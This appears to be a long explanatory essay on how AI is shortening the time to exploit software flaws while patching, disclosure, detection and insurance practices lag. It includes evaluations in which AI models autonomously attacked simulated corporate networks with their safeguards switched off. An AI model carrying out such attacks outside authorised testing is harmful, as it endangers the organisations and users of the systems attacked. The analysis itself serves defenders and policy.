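DARPA, the US military's research agency, has held two large contests for automatic hacking and repair systems. The Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, more closely resembled a fight. According to Harvard Magazine, AI systems spent ten hours looking for weaknesses in one another's programs while protecting their own, with a $2 million prize for the winner. None of them used a language model like today's.

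The rules penalised patching. Owners lost points if a patch broke their program or slowed it down significantly. Installing the patch also took the program offline for one round, in which it scored nothing. A successful attack by a rival halved a program's score for that round.

Leaving a flaw unpatched could therefore be better. Suppose rivals exploit a flaw in a fraction *q* of rounds, and a patch fixes it completely without affecting the program's speed. If a safe round is worth 2 points and an attacked round 1, an unpatched program scores *n*(2 − *q*) over *n* rounds. A patched program scores 2(*n* − 1), because it scores nothing in the first round. The scores are equal when *n* = 2/*q*. If rivals attack in every round, the patched program catches up after two rounds. If they attack in one round out of ten, it takes 20, and if the patch slows the program down, it may never catch up.

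Companies face a similar choice when a patch requires restarting a busy system, which helps explain why they delay patching. But a contest point is worth the same whoever loses it, while a single successful attack can harm a company far more than an hour offline. AI attackers also raise *q*, which strengthens the case for patching immediately.

The winning system, Mayhem, then entered a version of the competition for human hackers and lost badly. According to Harvard Magazine, Mayhem improved rapidly afterwards and the US Defense Department came to use it.

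DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025 and had no attackers. Seven teams built systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they knew what there was to find. The table gives the combined results for the finalists and for the larger field in the 2024 semifinal, taken from the organisers' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

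| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 70 (77%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Part of this impressive improvement may come from changes to the rules. Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, explain that the semifinal ran the systems in a restrictive sandbox and let them submit patches only for flaws they had found themselves. The final dropped both restrictions, which helped systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

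Accounts of the final also disagree about how long it took. Cybersecurity Dive reported that each team had four hours of cloud computing to search 54 million lines of code. Cen Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the competition's database, say the systems ran for about 143 hours and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The longer figure seems more reliable. If so, the systems found the 54 flaws in about six days, which is still fast but much slower than four hours.

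The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 (61%), the same share as for the planted flaws. But all 11 were in Java programs, and CyberScoop reported that the systems patched none of the real flaws they found in C, a language that much of the internet's basic software uses.

The contest tested repair under much easier conditions than a company would face. A patch was worth up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, and either lost as much as half its value if it came late. The penalties for mistakes were small. A system that got half its submissions on a challenge wrong lost about 6% of its score for that challenge. The organisers checked each patch against every team's demonstrations of the flaw, but nobody had to install it on a running system with customers waiting. The 45 minutes therefore exclude the testing and installation that take up most of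 the time in a race like the PaperCut one.

The skills involved are also useful to attackers. In some challenges, the systems had to examine a recent change to a program and find the flaw it had introduced. These challenges contained 30 of the 63 planted flaws that Cen Zhang and colleagues analysed. The program exploit_agent did something very similar with changes that removed a flaw. DARPA made four of the seven systems freely available on the day of the results, to give defenders "a much-needed edge", but attackers can download them too. The systems usually proved a flaw by making a program crash. Turning a crash into an exploit takes further work, but an attacker who starts with a reliable crash doesn't have to search for the flaw.

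## Which security practices assume that threats change slowly?

The systems in DARPA's contest needed 45 minutes to write a patch, but organisations take weeks to install one, partly because many security routines run at long intervals. Firms install updates once a month and bring in security testers once a year, and researchers give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. Other practices, such as virus signatures and insurance premiums, only work if attacks resemble past ones. All of this was reasonable when attackers typically needed months to exploit a new flaw, but by 2025 the average first attack came before the patch.

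### Monthly patching

Monthly patching assumes that attackers will need more than a month to turn a patch into an exploit. Installing patches in monthly batches lets a firm test them together and restart its systems during one planned outage, and it fits Microsoft's monthly releases. A patch released at a random point in a 30-day cycle waits 15 days on average before anyone starts to install it.

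Installing patches on a schedule was already risky in 2023. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, studied 138 flaws from that year that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, attackers first used 41 of them after a patch came out, most often within a month and nearly always within six months. They used the other 97 before a patch existed, so no installation schedule could have protected the first victims.

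### How long do attackers leave?

Mandiant summarises such data as the mean time to exploit, the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack. An attack before the patch counts as a negative time. The figures up to 2023 are from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the later ones are from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

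| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The dates behind these averages are partly guesswork. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* explains that victims often don't disclose when the first attack happened, or give only the month or quarter. Undisclosed early attacks would make the true averages even lower. But attackers will presumably first exploit some 2025 flaws in late 2026 or later, and counting those would raise the 2025 figure.

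Fast patching can still help when attackers first exploit flaws an average of seven days before the patch. Suppose they exploit seven flaws 16 days before the patch and three flaws 14 days after it. The mean is −7 days, but a firm that installs every patch within a week patches three of the ten flaws before anyone exploits them. Patching the other seven also helps, because more attackers usually follow the first. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more did so afterwards.

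The mean can fall because attackers exploit patched flaws sooner, because zero-days make up more of the total, or because attackers use zero-days for longer before the software's maker responds. Mandiant's series doesn't separate these causes. Zero-days rose from a little over 60% of exploited flaws to 70% in 2023, and the three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days. Faster patching by customers can do little about the part of the decline that comes from zero-days.

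A second measure shows the same trend. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found that the median time between a flaw being published and being added to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws (the known-exploited list) fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. This time also depends on how fast CISA adds flaws to the list. The number of severe new flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146.

### How long do organisations take?

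The best-known figures on patching are in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the latest edition of an annual study, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. It examined how 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws on the known-exploited list. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, they partly fixed another 58% and left 16% untouched.

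A flaw counts as fully patched only once every affected system has the fix. If a firm patches 99 of its 100 vulnerable computers in a week and the last one on day 43, its time to patch is 43 days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at nine days. Abbasi works for Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. Those records count instances, meaning one flaw on one machine, which probably explains why the nine-day figure seems to contradict Verizon's.

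Abbasi also tracked the share of instances still open each week after CISA listed the flaw. In 2025, 35% were open after four weeks, up from 27% in 2024, and about 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix.

Defenders' patching looks better over a longer period. In four years, the share of instances in the Qualys data still open after four weeks fell from 45% to 35%. The number still open nonetheless rose about sixfold, from 31 million to 184 million, because total instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. Some of that growth may just mean that Qualys was scanning more machines, in which case the overload is less dramatic than it looks.

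### Why the gap isn't 50 days

The 43-day and −7-day figures measure different things, so the 50-day difference between them does not show how long the typical firm is exposed.

| | Mandiant's time to exploit | Verizon's time to patch |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | One flaw across the whole world | One flaw in one organisation |
| Starts at | Release of the patch | Detection of the flaw |
| Ends at | First known attack on anyone | Fix on the last affected system |
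| Type of average | Mean | Median |

A few very early attacks can greatly lower a mean but barely affect a median. A particular firm may also be attacked long after the first attack on anyone, or never. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, so the 43-day median presumably leaves out the repairs they never finished.

A firm needs to patch each flaw before attackers try it, and average times wouldn't show whether it does, even if their definitions matched. Suppose attackers start trying one flaw on a firm on day 5 and another on day 95. A firm that patches the first on day 3 and the second on day 90 escapes both. If it patches the first on day 90 and the second on day 3, its average time to patch is the same, but attackers have 85 days to use the first flaw. The trends are still worth knowing, and both are bad for defenders.

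### Backlogs and the "patch wave"

Verizon's analysts mostly attribute the slowdown to the number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 flaws to fix that attackers were known to have exploited, up from 11 the year before, according to CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026*. The earlier formula for patches awaiting installation only holds if a firm installs patches as fast as new ones arrive, because otherwise the backlog keeps growing.

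Suppose a large company receives 150 urgent fixes a month and its staff can install 110. The queue grows by 40 a month, so 240 fixes are waiting after six months. A new fix that joins the back of the queue then has to wait over two months, even though the staff are working as fast as before.

Raising capacity to 150 a month would only stop the queue from growing. To clear it within another six months, the company would have to install 190 a month, 73% more than it does now.

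The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects many companies to face this problem at once. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, predicts "a rush of software updates" in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, as AI helps people find flaws that have built up over decades. Computer Weekly quotes him calling this a "forced correction". The NCSC advises organisations to fix internet-facing systems first, automate updates where possible and prepare to patch more often. It also warns that they may have to retire some old technology that nobody can secure.

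The wave of newly found flaws may pass, since there are only so many old flaws to find, but the backlog could last much longer. If the number of flaws reaching the company above fell to 100 a month after the first six months, its staff would shrink the backlog by only ten a month and take two years to clear it. Meanwhile, programmers and AI systems keep writing code with new flaws.

### Catalogues and severity scores

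Security teams with a long queue of unfixed flaws have relied on public catalogues to decide which to fix first. Each publicly reported flaw gets an identifier called a CVE number. The US standards agency NIST then used to study every flaw and add details to its National Vulnerability Database, including a severity score and a list of affected products. This process assumes that flaws arrive slowly enough for experts to study each one.

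NIST abandoned that aim on 15 April 2026. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff had processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still couldn't keep up. The database still lists every flaw, but NIST now adds details only to those that meet its priority criteria, and no longer routinely provides its own severity score when the submitter has given one. It also moved its backlog of unprocessed flaws from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

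Flaws on the known-exploited list have always had priority, so the change does little harm to their handling. It matters more for flaws that nobody has exploited yet, where an early warning would be most useful. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some serious flaws and invites users to request an analysis by email.

The known-exploited list can't fill this gap, because CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has used it in an attack. Some organisations patch flaws before CISA lists them. Abbasi found that they fixed 63.7 million instances early in 2025, 30% more than in the previous year. But the total number of instances grew much faster, so the share fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

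### Government deadlines

CISA can order US civilian agencies to fix flaws by a set date. Red Hat's *Implementing the CISA known exploited vulnerability mandate with greater ease* describes CISA's older rule, which gave agencies two weeks to fix a flaw on the known-exploited list, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. The six-month deadline assumes that attackers have mostly lost interest in old flaws.

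A new directive of 10 June 2026 replaced this rule. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists the four criteria that now determine the deadline:

- the affected system is open to the internet
- attackers are already exploiting the flaw
- they can fully automate the attack
- a successful attack gives them control of the system

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. An agency can comply by disabling the system or taking it off the internet, according to Satter (2026) in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reports that other flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months, or can wait for the next upgrade. TechTarget's *What CISA's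 new remediation directive means for CISOs* reports that Chris Butera, a CISA official, named AI as the main reason for the change. In its announcement, CISA (2026) said only that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack.

The directive sets stricter deadlines for a few flaws and looser ones for most. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade. If the company with 150 fixes a month had the same mix, it could postpone 90 of them, leaving 60, well within its capacity of 110. But its fixes were supposed to be urgent, so it could actually postpone fewer than 90. Postponing minor fixes also leaves more flaws for an adaptive worm to exploit.

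It is unclear whether agencies can meet the new deadline. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's known-exploited list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and, in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The deadline also assumes that a patch or some other protection exists, according to *CISA directive highlights risk based vulnerability management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

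Even a short patching deadline can start too late if it is set after attacks begin. The developers of Node.js, software that runs many web servers, released a fix for a serious flaw on 21 October 2026. *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (Rojas, 2026) reports that CISA gave agencies until 10 November after confirming attacks. An agency that fixed the flaw on the last permitted day would have been exposed for 20 days after the patch came out. CISA allowed much less time for exploited flaws in the programming language PHP. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) was written on a Tuesday, two days before the deadline.

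The June directive's deadlines become compulsory on 7 December 2026, the same day that new rules take effect for companies that sell cloud services to the government. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies these services, had planned to introduce the rules in June 2027. It now calls the monthly scans that most providers use "insufficient", and tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't.

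### Ninety days to fix a flaw

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a patch before publishing the details. The best-known example is Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws. It gives makers 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install the patch if it is ready within the 90 days (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

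A 90-day disclosure deadline, which gives a vendor time to patch a flaw before it is made public, assumes that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. If the chance that they do is 1% each month, it is about 3% over three months, which seems an acceptable risk in return for a well-tested patch. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to about 49%. These rates are invented, but they show how a sensible deadline can become reckless even if its rules stay the same.

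The extra 30 days are based on the assumption that attackers need the researcher's write-up, but exploit_agent worked from the patches themselves. Withholding the write-up still helps against less capable attackers. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic also generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details of flaws it reports.

When Project Zero revised its policy in July 2025, it kept its 90-day deadline but began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which maker had received the report and for which product. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, explained that patches are often delayed in passing from one company to another. A chip maker may fix its driver promptly, while the phone maker that uses the driver takes months to include the fix. Willis pointed out that the flaw remains on the phone until its owner installs the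 update.

Some researchers want to abandon the 90-day wait before disclosure. A post excerpted in OODA Loop's *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead* argues that software makers should patch every critical flaw immediately because language models have cut the time to find and exploit flaws to almost nothing. An August 2026 issue of the newsletter *Policy Pulse* reports that an AI system at Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during a single investigation. Immediate patching is good advice for a maker with one critical flaw, but few could fix 100 in a week, especially volunteers who maintain free packages in their spare time.

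In July, *Policy Pulse* (2026) warned that the volume of vulnerability reports was overwhelming maintainers, in its coverage of new government guidance on receiving them. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes bug-reporting programmes that closed because they couldn't handle the volume. If maintainers can't keep up, a shorter disclosure deadline would mostly lead to flaws being published without patches. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) drew attention to an article proposing that governments, software makers and emergency teams instead coordinate patching on a large scale.

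### Yearly tests and known signatures

Many firms pay specialists for a penetration test once a year, which assumes that neither the systems nor the attackers will change much before the next test. The median organisation gets 16 new known-exploited flaws a year, or about one every 23 days, so a clean result could be out of date within a month.

There is little direct evidence on how well yearly tests work. Matthew Hartman of Merlin Group told CPO Magazine that companies can't defend themselves with "periodic assessments" when attackers exploit flaws within hours, but he offered no measurements. A yearly test can still find lasting problems, such as a network where every machine can reach every other, but it is a poor way to check whether last week's patches are in place.

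Signature-based detection depends on attackers repeating themselves. A signature is a recognisable feature of an earlier attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server. Mandiant's data suggest that attackers repeat themselves less than they used to. Beacon, part of a hacking toolkit called Cobalt Strike, appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. Google's analysts began tracking 714 new families of malware in 2025. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, advises defenders to look for unusual behaviour as well as known signatures (Kutscher, 2026).

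Detecting malware by its behaviour should work for a while, because attackers' methods change more slowly than their programs. In Verizon's data, under 2.5% of AI-assisted malware used techniques that were rare or new to malware. A program that nobody has seen before still has to copy a customer database to steal it, and a detector can watch for that copying.

Security teams also tend to leave minor alerts until later, which assumes that a small break-in takes time to become a large one. One criminal group often breaks into a network and then hands access to another, which steals data or demands a ransom. Mandiant found that the median time to the hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in, rather than selling access afterwards, so a routine malware alert may be the only warning.

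Some attacks catch defenders unprepared because they are slow. Many firms delete their logs after 90 days, but Kutscher reports that intruders using a spying program called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. By the time a firm found them, it no longer had a record of how they got in. Faster detection would help, but so would keeping logs for longer.

### Insurance

Insurers set premiums largely from past claims, which works if next year's losses resemble last year's. Suppose an insurer sets its total premiums at the average of its last three years of claims. If claims grow by 5% a year, the premiums cover about 91% of the next year's claims, and a small margin makes up the difference. If claims double every year, from $10 million to $20 million to $40 million, the premiums bring in about $23 million, but the next year's claims are $80 million.

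Real insurers allow for trends, but they have to estimate those from past claims too, and the 2025 figures showed little sign of trouble ahead. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that the median ransom payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875 and that nearly 70% of ransomware victims paid nothing. Past claims also predict correlated failures poorly. In the earlier example of 100 firms that depend on one component, an insurer could go decades without a claim and then have to pay all 100 at once.

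Insurers can respond by demanding better security as well as charging more. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) suggests that they may adopt CISA's new deadlines as a benchmark, although the directive doesn't bind them. A firm that took 43 days to patch might then pay more for cover, or end up in a dispute with its insurer after a breach.

### Why is defensive work hard to speed up?

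*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, argues that in the near term defenders can't use AI to speed up as much as attackers can. AI can compress much of an attacker's work, such as studying a target, finding a flaw and writing a convincing email, into fewer steps. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything that people depend on. Attackers can also fail many times and need only one attempt to work, whereas a single mistake by a defender can disrupt an essential system such as payroll.

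A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share *p* of a job *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

*1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Suppose AI makes 90% of an attacker's work ten times faster, but only 30% of a defender's. Overall, the attacker becomes about 5.3 times faster and the defender about 1.4 times faster. If AI did its share of the work instantly, the attacker would be ten times faster and the defender still only about 1.4 times faster. These shares are made up, and the conclusion depends on them. If firms let software approve and install patches, AI would speed up a larger share of the defender's work.

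The repair data fit this argument. Even good security programmes leave 60–70% of known-exploited vulnerability instances open after a week, and Verizon's analysts suggest that this may be close to the limit for any process that waits for human approval. Abbasi concludes that firms need automated repair, though Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells roughly this kind of product. But the share of instances still open after four weeks fell from 45% to 27% between the first and third years of the data, which suggests that ordinary effort could still speed up repair before the volume jumped in 2025.

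Finding the vulnerable software can take longer than installing the patch. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck recalled in CPO Magazine that, after the Log4j flaw became public in 2021, many firms couldn't work out which of their programs contained it. Those that restricted outgoing traffic gained time to search. AI might well help with such a search, which would make some defensive work easier to speed up than the National Academies' argument implies.

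The National Academies compare the present to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. People could easily see what a new connection let them do, but had no good way to measure how safe it was. After several large incidents, software makers adopted safer methods, security became a profession, governments introduced reporting rules, and insurers began to sell cyber cover. The comparison offers reassurance that institutions can adapt, but less that they can do so quickly. The National Academies note that the US now depends far more on computers and that AI is spreading much faster.

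### Did the trouble start before AI?

Most of the fall in time to exploit happened before AI could have contributed much. The average had already dropped from 63 days to five by 2023, when language models were poor at hacking. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and blames most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. Verizon's analysts attribute the slower patching to the volume of flaws to patch, and their data end in October 2025, before the recent surge in AI-assisted flaw-hunting.

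*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's press release for its Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), emphasises that AI has cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Verizon's analysts, however, wrote that AI was mainly helping attackers automate familiar techniques, and that defences "don't need to be reinvented today". They added that this assessment might be obsolete by the time anyone read it.

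The objection is right about the causes, at least up to 2025. But a monthly patching cycle is too slow for an exploit that arrives in five days, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The objection also implies that AI is adding work to a system that was already failing to keep up, so even a modest increase in the number of flaws lengthens the backlog.

The increase may be large. The 263% rise NIST reported over five years averages about 29% a year, and submissions grew at close to that pace in the first three months of 2026, when they were nearly a third higher than a year before. But then, by Google's count, disclosures nearly doubled between January and August. Better reporting could explain some of that, but the more obvious explanation is AI tools that find a hundred critical flaws in two days.

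## How fast are AI attack skills growing, and have experts kept up?

The hacking tasks that leading AI models can complete are getting several times longer each year. Official forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 have mostly turned out too low, although security experts have good reasons to distrust alarming claims. Some people who respond to attacks and sort bug reports now have more work than they can handle. Researchers who measure AI's attack skills are running out of tests that are hard enough.

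### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures attack skill partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, and the model starts with a foothold inside the network. Nobody defends the network, and AISI deliberately left a route through it.

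*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the same computing budget, the average number of attack steps completed rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over those 18 months. The best single run completed 22. With a larger budget, the best model of early 2026 completed about half the steps on average, for roughly £65 a run.

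Each tenfold increase in the computing budget added roughly the same number of steps (a log-linear relationship). An attacker could therefore get further just by spending more, but going from £65 to £650 would add only about as many steps as going from £6.50 to £65. The researchers saw no sign of a limit.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. The following month, a newer version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy.

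| Results published | Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
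| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Kimi K3 matters more than its single success suggests because no provider controls who uses it. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, later released it as an open-weight model.

### What Zero Energy tested

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route, so the models had to find one the designers hadn't intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Successful runs cost a median of about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor. The quickest run took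 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test attack was easier than a real one in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions of the models, and the range had automatic security controls but no security team. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without any passwords. Other conditions made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud services or real users, which would have offered more ways in. AISI describes the result as a lower bound.

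A separate test suggests that the lack of a security team matters a lot. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. But it scored 52% at evading detection, against 51% for the older model, and it would need that skill on a network that people were monitoring.

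Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. OpenAI gives this rating to models that can either produce working zero-days of every severity for many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy shows the second ability. AISI and Irregular presumably set different standards for "hardened", which has no agreed technical meaning.

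### Why progress can look sudden

Irregular's simulated attacks make GPT-6 Astra look slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while on Zero Energy one always succeeded and the other always failed. Both impressions can be accurate, because a long attack needs many steps to go right. If a model completes each step with probability *p* and cannot retry, it completes an attack of *n* steps with probability:

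*pⁿ*

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 3% of its 32-step attacks. At 98% per step, it completes 52%. Testing only single steps would therefore show a modest improvement even though the model had gone from nearly useless to dangerous at whole attacks. Real models can retry failed steps, so the jump is usually less abrupt.

### How fast is the length of tasks doubling?

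Researchers try to avoid these jumps by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies this measure to hacking. AISI collected a set of separate tasks, timed experts on over a third of them, and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then worked out the length of task each model could complete 80% of the time on a fixed computing budget, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

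In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar figure from a second group. Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

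METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures mostly software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time for these tasks at about 3.6 months. METR's estimate is nine months newer than AISI's, and when AISI applied its own method to METR's earlier data, it got 4.2 months, close to its figure for hacking. Models are therefore not necessarily improving faster at software than at hacking.

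If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of:

*2^(12/d)*

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, largely software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

At METR's pace, a firm that plans its defences in January around models that can do an hour's work will face models that can do ten hours' work by the following January. At the pace AISI estimated in November 2025, the length of work models can do would have grown only 2.8-fold between yearly reviews. To keep growth between reviews to 2.8-fold at METR's pace, the firm would have to review its plan every five and a half months.

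An AI that can complete tasks ten times as long won't necessarily do ten times as much harm. AISI points out that models still struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and completing a longer task is only more dangerous if it gets an attacker something they want. But capabilities are growing fast enough that any list of what AI can't do should include the date it was written, since it may soon be outdated.

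Criminals who need an open-weight model are somewhat behind these figures. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a leading closed model from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one from seven months earlier on cyber ranges. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between a third and just over half as long as the leading closed models can. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra by about spring 2027.

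### Forecasts and what happened

In May 2025 the NCSC published an assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. It expected AI to make attacks more frequent and more effective, which has happened. It also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, that second judgement looks too cautious about what AI can do, and perhaps about what attackers are doing. The Zero Energy runs were automated end to end. Outside the laboratory, exploit_agent also worked without human help, though it is debatable whether it counts as "advanced", because others had already found and fixed the flaws it used. "Unlikely" also allowed for a chance of roughly 25–35% on the scale that British intelligence analysts use.

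fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC now considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. That seems to include the NCSC's own analysis. The NCSC recommends the same measures as before but wants organisations to take them sooner. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes a change in the "risk calculus for all organisations".

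AISI's forecasts fell behind within months. Someone who used its November 2025 estimate of an eight-month doubling time to plan two years ahead would have expected eightfold growth, whereas a doubling time of 4.7 months implies about 34-fold growth. AISI also spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence of a slowdown.

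FIRST, an international association of security response teams, also underestimated how many software flaws would receive CVE numbers in 2026. By the mid-year update, the count was running 46% above its February forecast, according to the Center for Internet Security, and FIRST raised its projection for the year to about 66,000. The excess came partly from AI-assisted searching and partly from one company working through a backlog of older flaws that had never received a number.

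These errors are all in the same direction, but this is only limited evidence of a systematic bias because they aren't independent. Several come from one institute and concern the same few models. People are also more likely to report a forecast that AI progress has exceeded than one that was about right. Schneier's 2021 judgement that fully autonomous attacks were years away held up well, although "years" is vague. Industry surveys add little because they tend to ask security professionals how worried they are, which can't be checked against outcomes. The record is thin, but it gives little support to anyone who expects progress to be slower than the official forecasts.

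### Does experience help or mislead?

People who have worked in security for decades have mostly seen attackers' abilities grow gradually, and a natural way to predict next year is to add last year's change. This method underestimates growth when abilities keep doubling. Suppose the best model can do one-hour tasks today and two-hour tasks 3.6 months from now. Someone who expects another hour every 3.6 months will predict about 4.3-hour tasks after a year, but if the doubling continues, the best model will be able to do tasks of about ten hours.

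First-hand experience of AI also goes out of date. An engineer who tried a model 18 months ago and found it hopeless at tasks longer than ten minutes was probably right. At METR's pace, that limit would have doubled five times since then, to over five hours.

But security experts have often been right to ignore alarms. In early 1992 newspapers repeated an estimate that the Michelangelo virus would strike as many as five million computers on 6 March. Later estimates put the number at 10,000 to 20,000. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life, and nothing on that scale has followed. Claims about AI have been overstated too. Thesis9 points out that some coverage of Zero Energy said the model did in five hours what had taken people five months. People had spent those months building the network, so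 the comparison doesn't show how the model's speed compares with that of human attackers.

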